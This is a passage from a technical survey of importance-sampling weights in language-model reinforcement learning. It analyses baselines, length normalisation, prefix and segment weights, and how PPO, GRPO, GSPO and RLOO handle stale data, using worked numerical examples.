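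In the two-token example, the scores are 2.5 for "aa", −3.75 for "ab" and "ba", and −10 for "bb". Capping the weight at 2 gives

$$m=0.25\,(2\times2.5-2\times0.64\times3.75-0.16\times10)=-0.35.$$

With rewards of 1 and 0, the slope is 1.25. If a developer recorded the same ratings as 5 and 4 instead, the slope would be $1.25-4\times0.35=-0.15$. Training would then make "a" less likely, although "aa" is still the best response.

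Han and Hu propose using the covariance between the reward and the weighted score as the target instead. With $Y=f(w)\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$,

$$\operatorname{Cov}_\mu(R,Y)=\mathbb{E}_\mu[RY]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[Y].$$

A constant added to $R$ cancels. If the weights are exact, the second term is zero and the covariance equals the true gradient. In the example with a cap of 2, the covariance is $1.25+0.25\times0.35\approx1.34$, whichever rating scale the developer uses. The remaining difference from 1.6 is bias from the cap itself.

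With response-level weights, a group-mean baseline estimates this covariance without any further change. Suppose the log has $G$ independent responses to one prompt, and let $b_i$ be the average reward of all of them except response $i$. Since $b_i$ is independent of response $i$ and averages to $\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[(R_i-b_i)Y_i]=\mathbb{E}_\mu[RY]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[Y]=\operatorname{Cov}_\mu(R,Y).$$

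Using the mean of the whole group, $\bar R$, gives the same estimate apart from a factor of $(G-1)/G$. Subtracting the average $m$ from each $Y_i$ would not change the estimate, because the deviations $R_i-\bar R$ sum to zero and still do when multiplied by a constant.

Chat logs often have only one response per prompt, so there is no group to average. The baseline can instead come from a model that predicts $\mu$'s average reward for each prompt, but this leaves a bias equal to the model's prediction error multiplied by $m$.

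Token-level weights need a further correction because the average score now depends on the prefix. Write $Y_t=f(\rho_t)\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)$ for one token's weighted score. Its average over $\mu$'s next tokens is

$$\bar s(s_t)=\sum_v\mu(v\mid s_t)\,f(\rho_v)\,\nabla\log\pi(v\mid s_t),$$

where $\rho_v$ is the ratio for token $v$. Han and Hu define the token-level target as the average of $\sum_tA^\mu(s_t,y_t)Y_t$, which is the surrogate gradient with limited ratios. They show that it equals the covariance between the reward and the centred scores $\sum_t(Y_t-\bar s(s_t))$. A group-mean baseline without centring instead estimates

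$$\operatorname{Cov}_\mu\Big(R,\sum_tY_t\Big)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}_\mu\Big(R,\sum_t\big(Y_t-\bar s(s_t)\big)\Big)}_{\text{token-level target}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}_\mu\Big(R,\sum_t\bar s(s_t)\Big)}_{\text{remaining bias}}.$$

At the response level, the average score is constant for each prompt, so it has no covariance with the reward. At the token level, the sum of the average scores varies between responses, and it can covary with the reward because some prefixes lead to higher rewards than others.

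The two-token example has a small bias of this kind when each token ratio is capped at 1.2. For the probability of a second "a" after a first "a", the average score $\bar s$ is −0.25 after a first "a" and zero after a first "b", where this probability plays no part. A reward also requires a first "a", so the average score and the reward are correlated, and the remaining bias is −0.031. The group-mean baseline gives 0.406 instead of the token-level target of 0.438. Without a cap, both would be 0.5.

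Marek and Ryabinin call the uncentred part of the update *drift*. Without weights, $\bar s$ is the direction of supervised training on $\mu$'s own text, so a positive reward pulls $\pi$ towards $\mu$. With a group-mean baseline, the drift pulls $\pi$ towards $\mu$ after prefixes that usually lead to success and away from it after prefixes that contain a mistake. As training continues, each new $\mu$ is an altered copy of the latest $\pi$, so the errors can accumulate across updates.

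Their proposed solution, *score centering*, subtracts $\bar s$ at each position. To avoid storing the full distribution, they record only $\mu$'s 128 most likely tokens and approximate the rest using $\pi$'s probabilities, rescaled to the correct total. The recorded tokens covered more than 99.9% of the probability on average in all but their most heavily quantised large-model setting. A log with only the sampled token's probability is not enough for this correction. Using an exact value function as a baseline at every prefix would also remove the drift on average, but the trainer would have to learn that function.

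Han and Hu therefore recommend using only a group-mean baseline with response-level weights, and adding score centring when a trainer limits token-level ratios. Their analysis covers rules that depend only on the ratio, so it does not directly cover the minimum in PPO's objective, which also depends on the sign of the advantage.

### VESPO's smooth weight function

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, replace the hard limit with a smooth function of the whole-response weight. They start from the fact that any response-level rule corresponds to sampling from some distribution $Q$ proportional to $\mu f(w)$. A cap, for example, gives $Q\propto\min(\pi,C\mu)$. Instead of choosing $f$ directly, they choose $Q$ to minimise

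$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\mu)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\log w]$$

subject to an upper limit on $\mathbb{E}_Q[w]$. The first term keeps $Q$ close to the logged responses, the second favours responses that $\pi$ prefers, and the limit controls the variance. Setting the derivative with respect to $Q$ to zero gives $Q\propto\mu\,w^\alpha e^{-\lambda w}$, where $\lambda$ enforces the limit. After rescaling so that $f(1)=1$, the weight function is

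$$f(w)=w^{c_1}e^{c_2(1-w)}.$$

The function rises from zero, peaks at $w=c_1/c_2$ and then falls smoothly towards zero. The derivation determines its shape, but the user chooses the constants. Shen and colleagues use $(c_1,c_2)=(2,3)$ for positive advantages and $(3,2)$ for negative ones, which give maximum weights of 1.21 and 1.24 respectively.

For large weights, VESPO's function acts more like a gradual mask than a cap. In the two-token example, it reduces the weight on "aa" from 2.56 to 0.06. With a baseline of 0.25, VESPO's slope is 0.29, compared with 0.40 for masking above 2 and 1.34 for truncation at 2. Most of VESPO's slope comes from making "ab" and "ba" less likely.

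Shen and colleagues give the discontinuity of hard limits as a reason to use a smooth function. That criticism applies to masks and to PPO's clipping, where the gradient suddenly drops to zero, but not to a cap used as a fixed multiplier, which has no such jump.

VESPO does not normalise for length, so it also treats short and long responses differently. With the spread that Mao and colleagues measured, a positive-advantage response whose log weight is one standard deviation above zero gets a VESPO weight of about 0.63 at 100 tokens, 0.05 at 1,000, and practically zero at 10,000.

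## Weights over prefixes, segments and length-normalised responses

Before limiting a weight, a trainer must decide which token ratios go into it. Researchers have proposed several options between using a single token ratio and multiplying all of them. Some methods multiply the ratios up to the current token, while others average them over the response, a segment or a turn.

### Prefix weights

Zhang and colleagues multiply each token's gradient term by its prefix weight $w_{1:t}$, so that the weight covers the token and everything before it. They call the method Cumulative Token Policy Optimization, or CTPO. It rests on a proposition that prefix weights give the exact gradient:

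$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_{1:t}\,A(s_t,y_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]=\nabla J(\pi).$$

The reasoning is the same as for per-decision importance sampling. The term at position $t$ depends only on the text up to and including token $t$, so it doesn't need the later ratios. Weighting by the remaining ratios gives the average of $A\,\nabla\log\pi$ over $\pi$'s own text, which is the true gradient term if $A$ is $\pi$'s advantage, $A^\pi$.

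Prefix weights also vary less than whole-response weights. Splitting $w$ at position $t$ and applying the law of total variance gives

$$\operatorname{Var}_\mu(w)=\operatorname{Var}_\mu(w_{1:t})+\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w_{1:t}^2\operatorname{Var}_\mu(w_{t+1:T}\mid y_{1:t})\big].$$

The second term is positive whenever the two models differ at some later point that $\mu$ can reach. If the ratios are independent and every position has the same chi-squared divergence of 0.01, a response of 1,000 tokens has these variances:

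| Position | Variance of the prefix weight | Variance of the whole-response weight, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 12,300 |
| 500 | 144 | 146 |
| 900 | 7,700 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 1 |

The saving is enormous for early tokens and disappears at the last one, where the prefix weight is the whole-response weight. Late tokens therefore still need a limit. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of $\log w_{1:t}$ was nearly proportional to $\sqrt t$ at three points in a training run on Qwen3-4B. When they clipped to a fixed range of 0.5 to 5, the share of clipped tokens rose from almost nothing at the start of a response to as much as 20% near the end. CTPO instead widens the range with position:

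$$e^{-0.025\sqrt t}\;\le\;w_{1:t}\;\le\;e^{0.05\sqrt t}.$$

This allows weights from 0.98 to 1.05 at the first token, 0.78 to 1.65 at the 100th and 0.45 to 4.9 at the 1,000th. With these limits, the share of weights clipped stayed at about 5–10% throughout the response. FSPO's limits grow at the same rate, but FSPO has one weight per response, so it evens out clipping across responses of different lengths rather than across token positions. At position 8,000, the last that Zhang and colleagues allowed, CTPO's upper limit is almost 90, so a few late tokens can still dominate an update.

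### Why an outcome reward breaks the proposition

The proposition requires an advantage that depends only on the text so far and that assumes $\pi$ will write the rest. In practice, CTPO does not use one. To avoid training a value model, Zhang and colleagues give every token in a response the same advantage, calculated by comparing the response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. That reward also depends on the tokens after position $t$, which $\mu$ wrote, so prefix weights correct the state mismatch but not the continuation mismatch.

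In the two-token example, only "aa" earns a reward. Its prefix weights are 1.6 and 2.56, and each "a" contributes 1.25 to the gradient of the log-probability. The derivatives are then

- $0.25\times1.6\times1.25=0.5$ for the first "a", where the exact value is 0.8, and
- $0.25\times2.56\times1.25=0.8$ for a second "a" after a first "a", which is exact.

Token-level weighting gave 0.5 for both. Prefix weights therefore fully correct the last token but do not correct the first. In the variant where any response beginning with "b" earns 0.6, the derivative for the first "a" is still −0.1 instead of +0.2, so training would push the first token in the wrong direction.

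Zhang and colleagues call the prefix weight unbiased and say the later ratios add unnecessary variance. Both statements are correct if a value model supplies $A^\pi$. With an outcome reward, only the later ratios correct for the ending having been sampled from $\mu$ instead of $\pi$.

A value model could repair the method, and it need not even be a model of $\pi$. A log naturally trains a model of what happens when $\mu$ finishes the response. With $\mu$'s advantages, the performance difference identity becomes

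$$J(\pi)=J(\mu)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_{1:t}\,A^\mu(s_t,y_t)\Big],$$

and its derivative is the exact gradient, provided the program differentiates every ratio in each prefix weight. In the example, the expectation works out to $pq-0.25$. Adding $J(\mu)=0.25$ gives $pq$, the true average reward, and both derivatives are 0.8. If the value model estimates $A^\pi$ instead, the program must treat each prefix weight as a fixed multiplier, as the proposition does.

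CTPO's published objective multiplies the prefix weight by the outcome advantage and has no stop-gradient on the earlier ratios. If it is differentiated as written, the first token also receives gradient from every later prefix weight. On fresh samples, where all the weights are 1, the first of 1,000 tokens would count 1,000 times as much as the last. Implementations can avoid this by holding the earlier ratios fixed when differentiating.

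### GSPO's length-normalised ratio

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), from Alibaba's Qwen team, includes every ratio in the response but averages them. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, define the length-normalised ratio as

$$s(y)=w(y)^{1/T}=\exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\rho_t\Big)$$

and apply PPO's rule once per response:

$$\min\big(s(y)A(y),\ \mathrm{clip}(s(y),1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,A(y)\big).$$

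The advantage $A(y)$ is the response's reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. Since $\nabla s=s\,\nabla\log s$, a response that keeps its gradient contributes

$$s(y)\,A(y)\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t).$$

Every token in a response has the same multiplier. Zheng, Liu and colleagues contrast this with GRPO, an earlier method that uses the same kind of advantage but gives each token its own ratio. They blame GRPO's uneven multipliers for training runs that collapsed and could not recover, even when restarted from an earlier checkpoint.

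Their theoretical argument has two parts. The first is that importance sampling works by averaging over many samples, but a trainer has only one token from each next-token distribution, so a token ratio cannot correct the distribution and only adds noise. This objection is weak because an importance-weighted average is unbiased even with a single sample from each distribution, and the errors average out over positions and prompts. The objection would also apply to weighting whole responses, since a trainer sees only a handful of the astronomically many possible responses to each prompt.

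The second part is the principle that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". Lambert's textbook also presents this idea as the motivation for GSPO. Having a single score for the response is a reason to treat the response as one action, but the correct weight is then $w$, whereas GSPO uses the $T$-th root of $w$.

That root is not an importance weight. In the two-token example, the length-normalised ratios are 1.6 for "aa", 0.8 for "ab" and "ba", and 0.4 for "bb". They average to 0.9 under $\mu$, whereas importance weights average to 1. The weighted average reward is $0.25\times1.6=0.40$, below the true value of 0.64, and dividing by 0.9 raises it only to 0.44.

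The gap is wider for long responses. In the earlier example of 1,000 two-way choices, $\pi$ raises one option from 50% to 55%. The whole-response weight is 0.007 for a typical response and about 150 for one with 550 of the favoured token. The two responses' length-normalised ratios are 0.995 and 1.005. A developer who reweighted a log with these ratios would get almost exactly the old model's average rating.

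### What length normalisation buys

Zheng, Liu and colleagues give two practical reasons for taking the root. First, without it, a few tokens can change the weight dramatically. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 10, the whole-response weight grows tenfold, but the length-normalised ratio grows by only 0.23%. Second, the root puts the ratios of responses of all lengths on a similar scale, so a trainer can set one clipping range for all of them. In their experiments, the clipping range was 0.9997 to 1.0004 for GSPO and 0.8 to 1.27 for the token ratios in GRPO.

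Those limits are looser than they look. An upper limit of 1.0004 on the length-normalised ratio is equivalent to a limit on the whole-response weight of 1.04 for 100 tokens, 1.49 for 1,000 tokens and 55 for 10,000 tokens. FSPO tries to remove this uneven treatment of lengths.

Since $s$ is so close to 1, GSPO is nearly an unweighted gradient combined with a rule for dropping responses. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) supports this reading with a preliminary experiment on one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. It compared GSPO with and without multiplying the gradient by $s$, clipping by response in both cases, and the learning curves mostly overlapped.

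It also suggests another explanation for a result that Zheng, Liu and colleagues find counter-intuitive. GSPO learned faster than GRPO even though it clipped about a hundred times as large a fraction of tokens. They conclude that token-level gradients must be noisy. GSPO may instead have learned faster because dropping many of the responses that have moved furthest from $\mu$ improves stability, whatever weight the remaining responses have.

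Averaging has a clearer advantage for mixture-of-experts models. In a 48-layer Qwen3-30B-A3B model, Zheng, Liu and colleagues found that each gradient update changed about 10% of the experts selected for the same response. This makes individual token ratios fluctuate, while their average over a long response changes much less. For the same reason, the researchers suggest that GSPO could use the inference engine's token probabilities directly instead of recomputing them in the training program.

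That suggestion holds only if the mismatch between the engines is small, because averaging removes only errors that cancel. The average of $\log\rho_t$ under $\mu$ is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ at that position. If engine mismatch alone produces an average divergence above 0.0003 per token, a typical long response falls below GSPO's lower limit before the first update. PPO's rule would then remove the gradient from such responses only when their advantage is negative.

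### The reply to the unit-matching argument

Five months after GSPO, its first author, Chujie Zheng, published a defence of token-level objectives with Lin and colleagues. Their first-order derivation shows that token ratios can be used with a response-level reward as long as $\pi$ stays close to $\mu$. The unit of the reward therefore does not determine the unit of the weight, which depends more on how far the two models have drifted apart.

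They also object to length normalisation itself. On fresh samples, $s=1$ and GSPO's gradient for a response is $\frac{A}{T}\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)$, whereas the true gradient has no factor of $1/T$. If all responses had the same length, this factor would only change the step size. With mixed lengths, each token of a correct 100-token answer gets ten times the weight of each token of an equally good 1,000-token answer. The update is therefore not proportional to the gradient of the average reward, even before $\pi$ has changed. GRPO's usual objective has the same problem, because it also averages over the tokens of each response.

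The reply undermines GSPO's unit-matching argument more than its method, since dropping whole responses can still be useful even if one rejects that argument. Zheng, Lin and colleagues clip by token, say that this worked decently, and leave clipping by response to future work. They also rely on Routing Replay to keep mixture-of-experts training stable when they reuse samples, although the GSPO paper presented not needing Routing Replay as one of the method's main benefits.

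### Averaging over the prefix

A length-normalised ratio can hide changes in the middle of a response. Suppose the ratios of the first 500 tokens multiply to 10 and those of the next 500 multiply to 0.1. The overall ratio is exactly 1, although $\pi$ is ten times as likely as $\mu$ to write the first half. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to GSPO in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*. They add that dropping a whole response discards tokens to which the two models still assign similar probabilities.

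TAPO weights token $t$ by the geometric mean of the ratios up to that point, $(w_{1:t})^{1/t}$, and treats this weight as a fixed multiplier. Like CTPO, it starts from a theorem that requires prefix weights and $\pi$'s own advantage, but uses an outcome advantage in training. The continuation mismatch remains for the same reason as in CTPO.

Taking the root loses most of the state correction as well. If the log ratios are independent and normal with variance $\sigma^2$, as Cai and colleagues assume, the variance of the root shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$, and the root converges to the constant $e^{-\sigma^2/2}$. Late tokens therefore get almost the same multiplier whether $\pi$ is much more or much less likely than $\mu$ to write the text before them. A nearly constant multiplier cannot close the gap between the two state distributions, although Cai and colleagues describe TAPO as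 doing so.

The table compares the weights on the two-token example. Each cell gives the derivative for the first "a", then for a second "a" that follows it, without clipping or division by length. The last column subtracts a baseline of 0.25, the average reward under $\mu$.

| Weight on each token's term | Reward alone | Reward minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-response weight (exact) | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 |
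| Prefix weight | 0.50, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.80 |
| Token ratio | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| GSPO's ratio | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69, 0.63 |
| TAPO's ratio | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.63 |

In the middle column, GSPO and TAPO match the token ratio because both tokens of "aa" have a ratio of 1.6, so their geometric mean is also 1.6. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged for the first three weights, but changes it for GSPO and TAPO because their geometric means do not keep the average weighted score at zero. Here the baseline happens to move both results closer to the exact values.

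TAPO's clipping range narrows along the response, from 0.2 on either side of 1 at the first token to GSPO's tiny range at the last. This is consistent with CTPO's widening range, because CTPO limits the prefix weight and TAPO limits its $t$-th root. Taking the root divides the logarithm by $t$, so a limit that grows with $\sqrt t$ on the log of the prefix weight shrinks with $1/\sqrt t$ on the log of its root.

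The two papers have conflicting results on whether the product itself is usable. Cai and colleagues found training with the plain prefix weight highly unstable, and discarding extreme values did not prevent a collapse. Zhang and colleagues report stable training with prefix weights and widening limits. Their responses had at most 8,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 for Cai and colleagues, and the limits also differed. Either difference could explain the conflict.

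### Treating some old tokens as fresh

Another way to control the ratios adapts rejection sampling, which turns samples from one distribution into samples from another by discarding some of them. The trainer applies a rejection test to each token and treats the tokens that pass as if $\pi$ had generated them, giving them a ratio of 1. The other tokens keep their ordinary ratio. This changes only the ratios, so a trainer can add it to most existing methods.

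Ordinary rejection sampling accepts each token with a probability proportional to its ratio and discards the rest. In the two-token example, it accepts every "a" and a quarter of the "b"s, so 80% of the accepted tokens are "a", the same as under $\pi$. If the trainer instead keeps the rejected "b"s and weights them by their ratio of 0.4, "a" makes up only about 65% of the total weight, so the result still partly reflects $\mu$.

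As more ratios equal 1, the token-level and whole-response gradients become more alike. This helps stability, but agreement between the gradients is weak evidence of accuracy, because setting every ratio to 1 would make them identical while removing the correction.

### Segments and turns

Several methods choose a unit larger than a token and smaller than a response. If $U$ is the set of tokens in a unit, each of them computes

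$$r_U=\Big(\prod_{t\in U}\rho_t\Big)^{1/|U|}$$

and uses it for every token in that unit, ignoring the ratios elsewhere. GSPO is the special case with one unit.

*HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) cuts a response where the model was unsure how to continue, as measured by entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and low when one is nearly certain. It smooths the sequence of $\mu$'s per-token entropies and places a boundary at each sufficiently high peak, with a minimum distance between boundaries. *ESPO* (Sheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also uses entropy, but it puts all tokens with similar entropy in one group, even if they are scattered across the response. *Workflow-R1* (Kong, Qu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that calls tools over several turns, and its unit is one turn, which contains the model's reasoning and the tool call or answer that follows.

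| Method | Unit | Share of the response's gradient per unit | Clipping range |
|---|---|---|---|
| HISPO | Consecutive tokens between entropy peaks | Larger for higher average entropy | Same for all units |
| ESPO | All tokens in one entropy range | Equal | Wider for higher entropy |
| Workflow-R1 | One turn | Equal | Same for all units |

The third column has a large effect even on fresh samples, where all ratios are 1. Suppose HISPO divides a response into segments of 10 and 990 tokens with the same average entropy. Each segment gets half of the gradient, so a token in the short segment counts 99 times as much as one in the long segment. Kong and colleagues want something similar for turns, so that a turn doesn't gain influence merely by being long. Either choice may help training, but it changes the objective and does not correct for old data.

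ESPO's published formula also multiplies the group's ratio by the token's own ratio. GSPO's token-level variant has a similar formula, but its extra factor always equals 1.

Kong and colleagues argue that a single ratio for a whole interaction cannot separate good steps from bad ones. Their own method cannot do so either, because it gives every turn the same advantage, based on the final outcome. A turn's ratio measures how much the model's behaviour in that turn has changed since it generated the data, not whether the turn helped. Lai-Dang and Shin acknowledge that their results do not prove that entropy peaks mark meaningful segment boundaries or that segmentation caused the gains.

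Larger units would have a clear theoretical meaning if these methods kept the full product inside each one. Each segment would then be a single action, and the surrogate objective would treat segments the way it normally treats tokens. If the toy example is extended to four tokens, with a reward only for "aaaa", the true average reward is $0.8^4\approx0.41$. The surrogate gives 0.21 with single tokens as units, 0.26 with two segments of two tokens, and the exact value with the whole response as one unit. Using the geometric mean instead loses this gradual improvement but lowers variance.

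The full product also works only if the text so far determines where a unit ends. Turns meet this condition because the model ends each one by producing a particular token. HISPO's segments depend on an entropy threshold that is a percentile of the whole response, so later tokens can affect whether an earlier segment has ended, and the ratios inside a segment need not average to 1.

### Conversations with several turns

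In a conversation, the model writes only some of the text. Let $h_k$ be the history before the model's $k$-th turn $y^{(k)}$, and let $u^{(k)}$ be the user's next message. The probability ratio for the whole conversation is

$$\prod_k\frac{\pi(y^{(k)}\mid h_k)\,P(u^{(k)}\mid h_k,y^{(k)})}{\mu(y^{(k)}\mid h_k)\,P(u^{(k)}\mid h_k,y^{(k)})}=\prod_k\frac{\pi(y^{(k)}\mid h_k)}{\mu(y^{(k)}\mid h_k)}.$$

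The user's probabilities $P$ cancel under the earlier assumption that the user's reply depends on the text and not on which model wrote it. Tool results cancel for the same reason if both models call the same version of the tool.

The assumption can fail if the new model is slower, if users know that the developer has replaced the old one, or if a search tool returns newer pages. Suppose that each reply in the two-token example is a separate turn, and 70% of users respond to a first "a" with a follow-up question. If that share is the same under both models, it cancels, and a conversation with two "a" replies still has a weight of 2.56. If only 50% of users ask a follow-up question because the new model is slower, the correct weight for that conversation is $2.56\times0.5/0.7\approx1.83$. The developer cannot detect this change from the old log.

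Running $\pi$ over a logged conversation also produces probabilities for the user's messages and the tool results. The model did not generate these tokens, so their ratios do not belong in the weight, and the developer has to mask them. The developer also has to keep every token that the model generated, including any reasoning that the user never saw.

The turns that go into the product depend on what the user rated and on what the developer wants to know:

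- If the rating covers the whole conversation, the weight includes the model's tokens from every turn.
- If the user rated turn $k$, and the developer wants $\pi$'s average rating when it conducts the conversation from the start, the weight includes turns 1 to $k$.
- If the developer takes the logged history as given and asks how users would rate $\pi$'s next reply, the weight includes turn $k$ alone.

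In the example, suppose the user rates the second reply 1 if both replies were "a" and 0 otherwise. Weighting by both turns gives an average rating of 0.64. Weighting by the second turn alone gives $0.25\times1.6=0.40$. This equals $0.5\times0.8$, the exact average rating when $\mu$ writes the first reply and $\pi$ writes the second. The lower figure is correct if a developer switches models in the middle of existing conversations, but too low if the developer launches the new model in new conversations.

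When each turn is rated separately, each can have its own advantage in training. Zheng, Liu and colleagues designed GSPO-token, the token-level variant of GSPO, with this in mind. It lets the advantage vary by token but gives every token the length-normalised ratio of the full interaction. A reply in the first turn can therefore lose its gradient because the model's behaviour changed in the fifth turn, even though nothing in the fifth turn could have affected the first turn's rating. Computing a separate ratio for each turn, as Workflow-R1 does, avoids this.

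## Which weighting PPO, GRPO, RLOO and DPO use

Papers on training methods rarely name their weighting, but a reader can usually work it out from the loss function by asking three questions:

1. What is one action, a token or a whole response?
2. Which ratio multiplies the gradient of the log-probability?
3. Whose probability is in the denominator of that ratio?

The third question matters because most losses involve two models besides the one being trained. The *old policy*, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, generated the training responses, so it is the logging policy $\mu$. The *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen model that the trained model should stay close to, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. Dividing by $\pi_{\text{old}}$ corrects for another policy having written the responses, while dividing by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ measures how far the model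 has moved from its starting point.

### PPO for human feedback

Much of the current practice goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The paper calls the training environment a "bandit environment", in which a *reward model* trained to predict human preferences scores each response. The printed objective also treats the response as a unit, with the regularised reward

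$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The same passage, however, adds the penalty at each token and mentions a value function initialized from the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes this token-level version, which uses an outcome reward and a penalty at every token, and traces it to InstructGPT. Ahmadian and colleagues write the ratio in PPO's objective as $\pi(y_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)$ and note that $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is not the reference model.

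*From r to Q* calls this combination a contradiction, because the reward model treats the response as one action while PPO optimises each token. But "bandit" describes the environment, and the token ratios belong to the optimiser. The two fit together because the token penalties add up to the response penalty:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

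Even with the penalty, then, both descriptions have the same objective. Only the weighting differs, and PPO's is token-level.

In the two-token example, a ratio changes the reward much more as an importance weight than as a penalty. Suppose $\mu$ is also the reference model. Then $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ and the whole-response weight both equal 2.56 for "aa". As an importance weight, this ratio multiplies the reward of 1 to give 2.56. As a penalty with $\beta=0.05$, the value in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, it lowers the reward by $0.05\times\log 2.56\approx0.05$.

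The probabilities written as $\pi_{\text{old}}$ can come from either the engine that generated the responses or the training program. If the training program recomputes them, the ratio corrects for policy staleness but not for engine mismatch.

### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to avoid training PPO's value model. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses from the old policy and uses their average reward as the baseline. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which response $i$ has $T_i$ tokens:

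$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big),\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}.$$

GRPO uses token-level weighting, like PPO. Its formula gives each token its own ratio and clips each ratio separately, although the advantage belongs to the whole response, as in a bandit method.

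If a group contains each response of the two-token example once, the advantage is 1.73 for "aa" and −0.58 for each of the others. The "a" in "ab" gets −0.58 although it was a good choice. Over the whole group, the first-position "a"s still get a total of $1.73-0.58=1.15$ and the first-position "b"s get −1.15. Comparing responses therefore favors the better first token, as a value model would, but with more noise.

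Dividing by the standard deviation gives each prompt its own multiplier. With rewards of 0 and 1, the multiplier is about 2 if half of the responses succeed and about 10 if 1% do. It changes how much each prompt counts but does not correct for which policy generated the responses.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) writes GRPO with the whole-response weight, $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$, and clips that instead of the usual token-level weights. If taken literally, this would be a very tight limit. With $\epsilon=0.2$ and the spread of log weights that Mao and colleagues measured, about 83% of 1,000-token responses would have weights outside the clipping range. The formula may just be shorthand for the token version, and checking the code would be the way to find out.

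GRPO also handles the reference model differently. Lambert notes that the standard version puts the KL distance in the loss instead of the reward, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also does. The DeepSeek-V3 report estimates this distance as

$$k=u-\log u-1,\qquad u=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

On fresh samples, $k$ averages to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Its gradient is $\nabla k=(1-u)\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$, so the reference-model ratio $u$ multiplies a gradient here, but it is not an importance weight because the reference model did not generate the responses.

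The average of this gradient is also not what the estimate's name suggests. Since $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero under $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k]=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)]=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

which is the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction. For a single token with $\pi=0.8$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}=0.5$, the slope is 1.88, while the slope of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is 1.39. The formula puts no $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$ ratio on this term, so after the first update on a batch it has a staleness error as well.

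### RLOO and reused samples

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues applied to human feedback in 2024, has a simpler update. It samples $k$ responses per prompt from the current policy and compares each reward with the average of the others:

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(x,y_i)-\frac1{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x),\qquad y_i\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x).$$

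The action is the whole response. There is no ratio and no denominator, because the formula assumes that $\pi$ itself wrote the responses.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLOO's comparison as an unbiased estimate of the advantage. This too depends on fresh samples. If the trainer reuses responses from $\mu$, the average of the other rewards estimates $\mu$'s average reward, and the update becomes

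$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(R(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

with $b=J(\mu)$. This raises the log-probability of logged responses that beat $\mu$'s average and lowers that of the rest, however much $\pi$ has already changed.

In the two-token example, the exact slope at $\pi$'s current probability of 0.8 for "a" is 1.6. Unweighted samples from $\mu$ give 0.63 without a baseline and 1.56 with a baseline of 0.25, which is close to the exact value only by luck. At a probability of 0.95, the exact slope is 1.9, but the unweighted update with the same baseline gives 5.3. This estimate grows without limit as the probability approaches 1, because the update keeps lowering the probability of responses that $\pi$ almost never produces.

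If a method treats the response as one action, the correction that matches is to multiply each term by the whole-response weight $w(y_i)$. The leave-one-out baseline then causes no bias, but the variance of $w$ carries over into the update.

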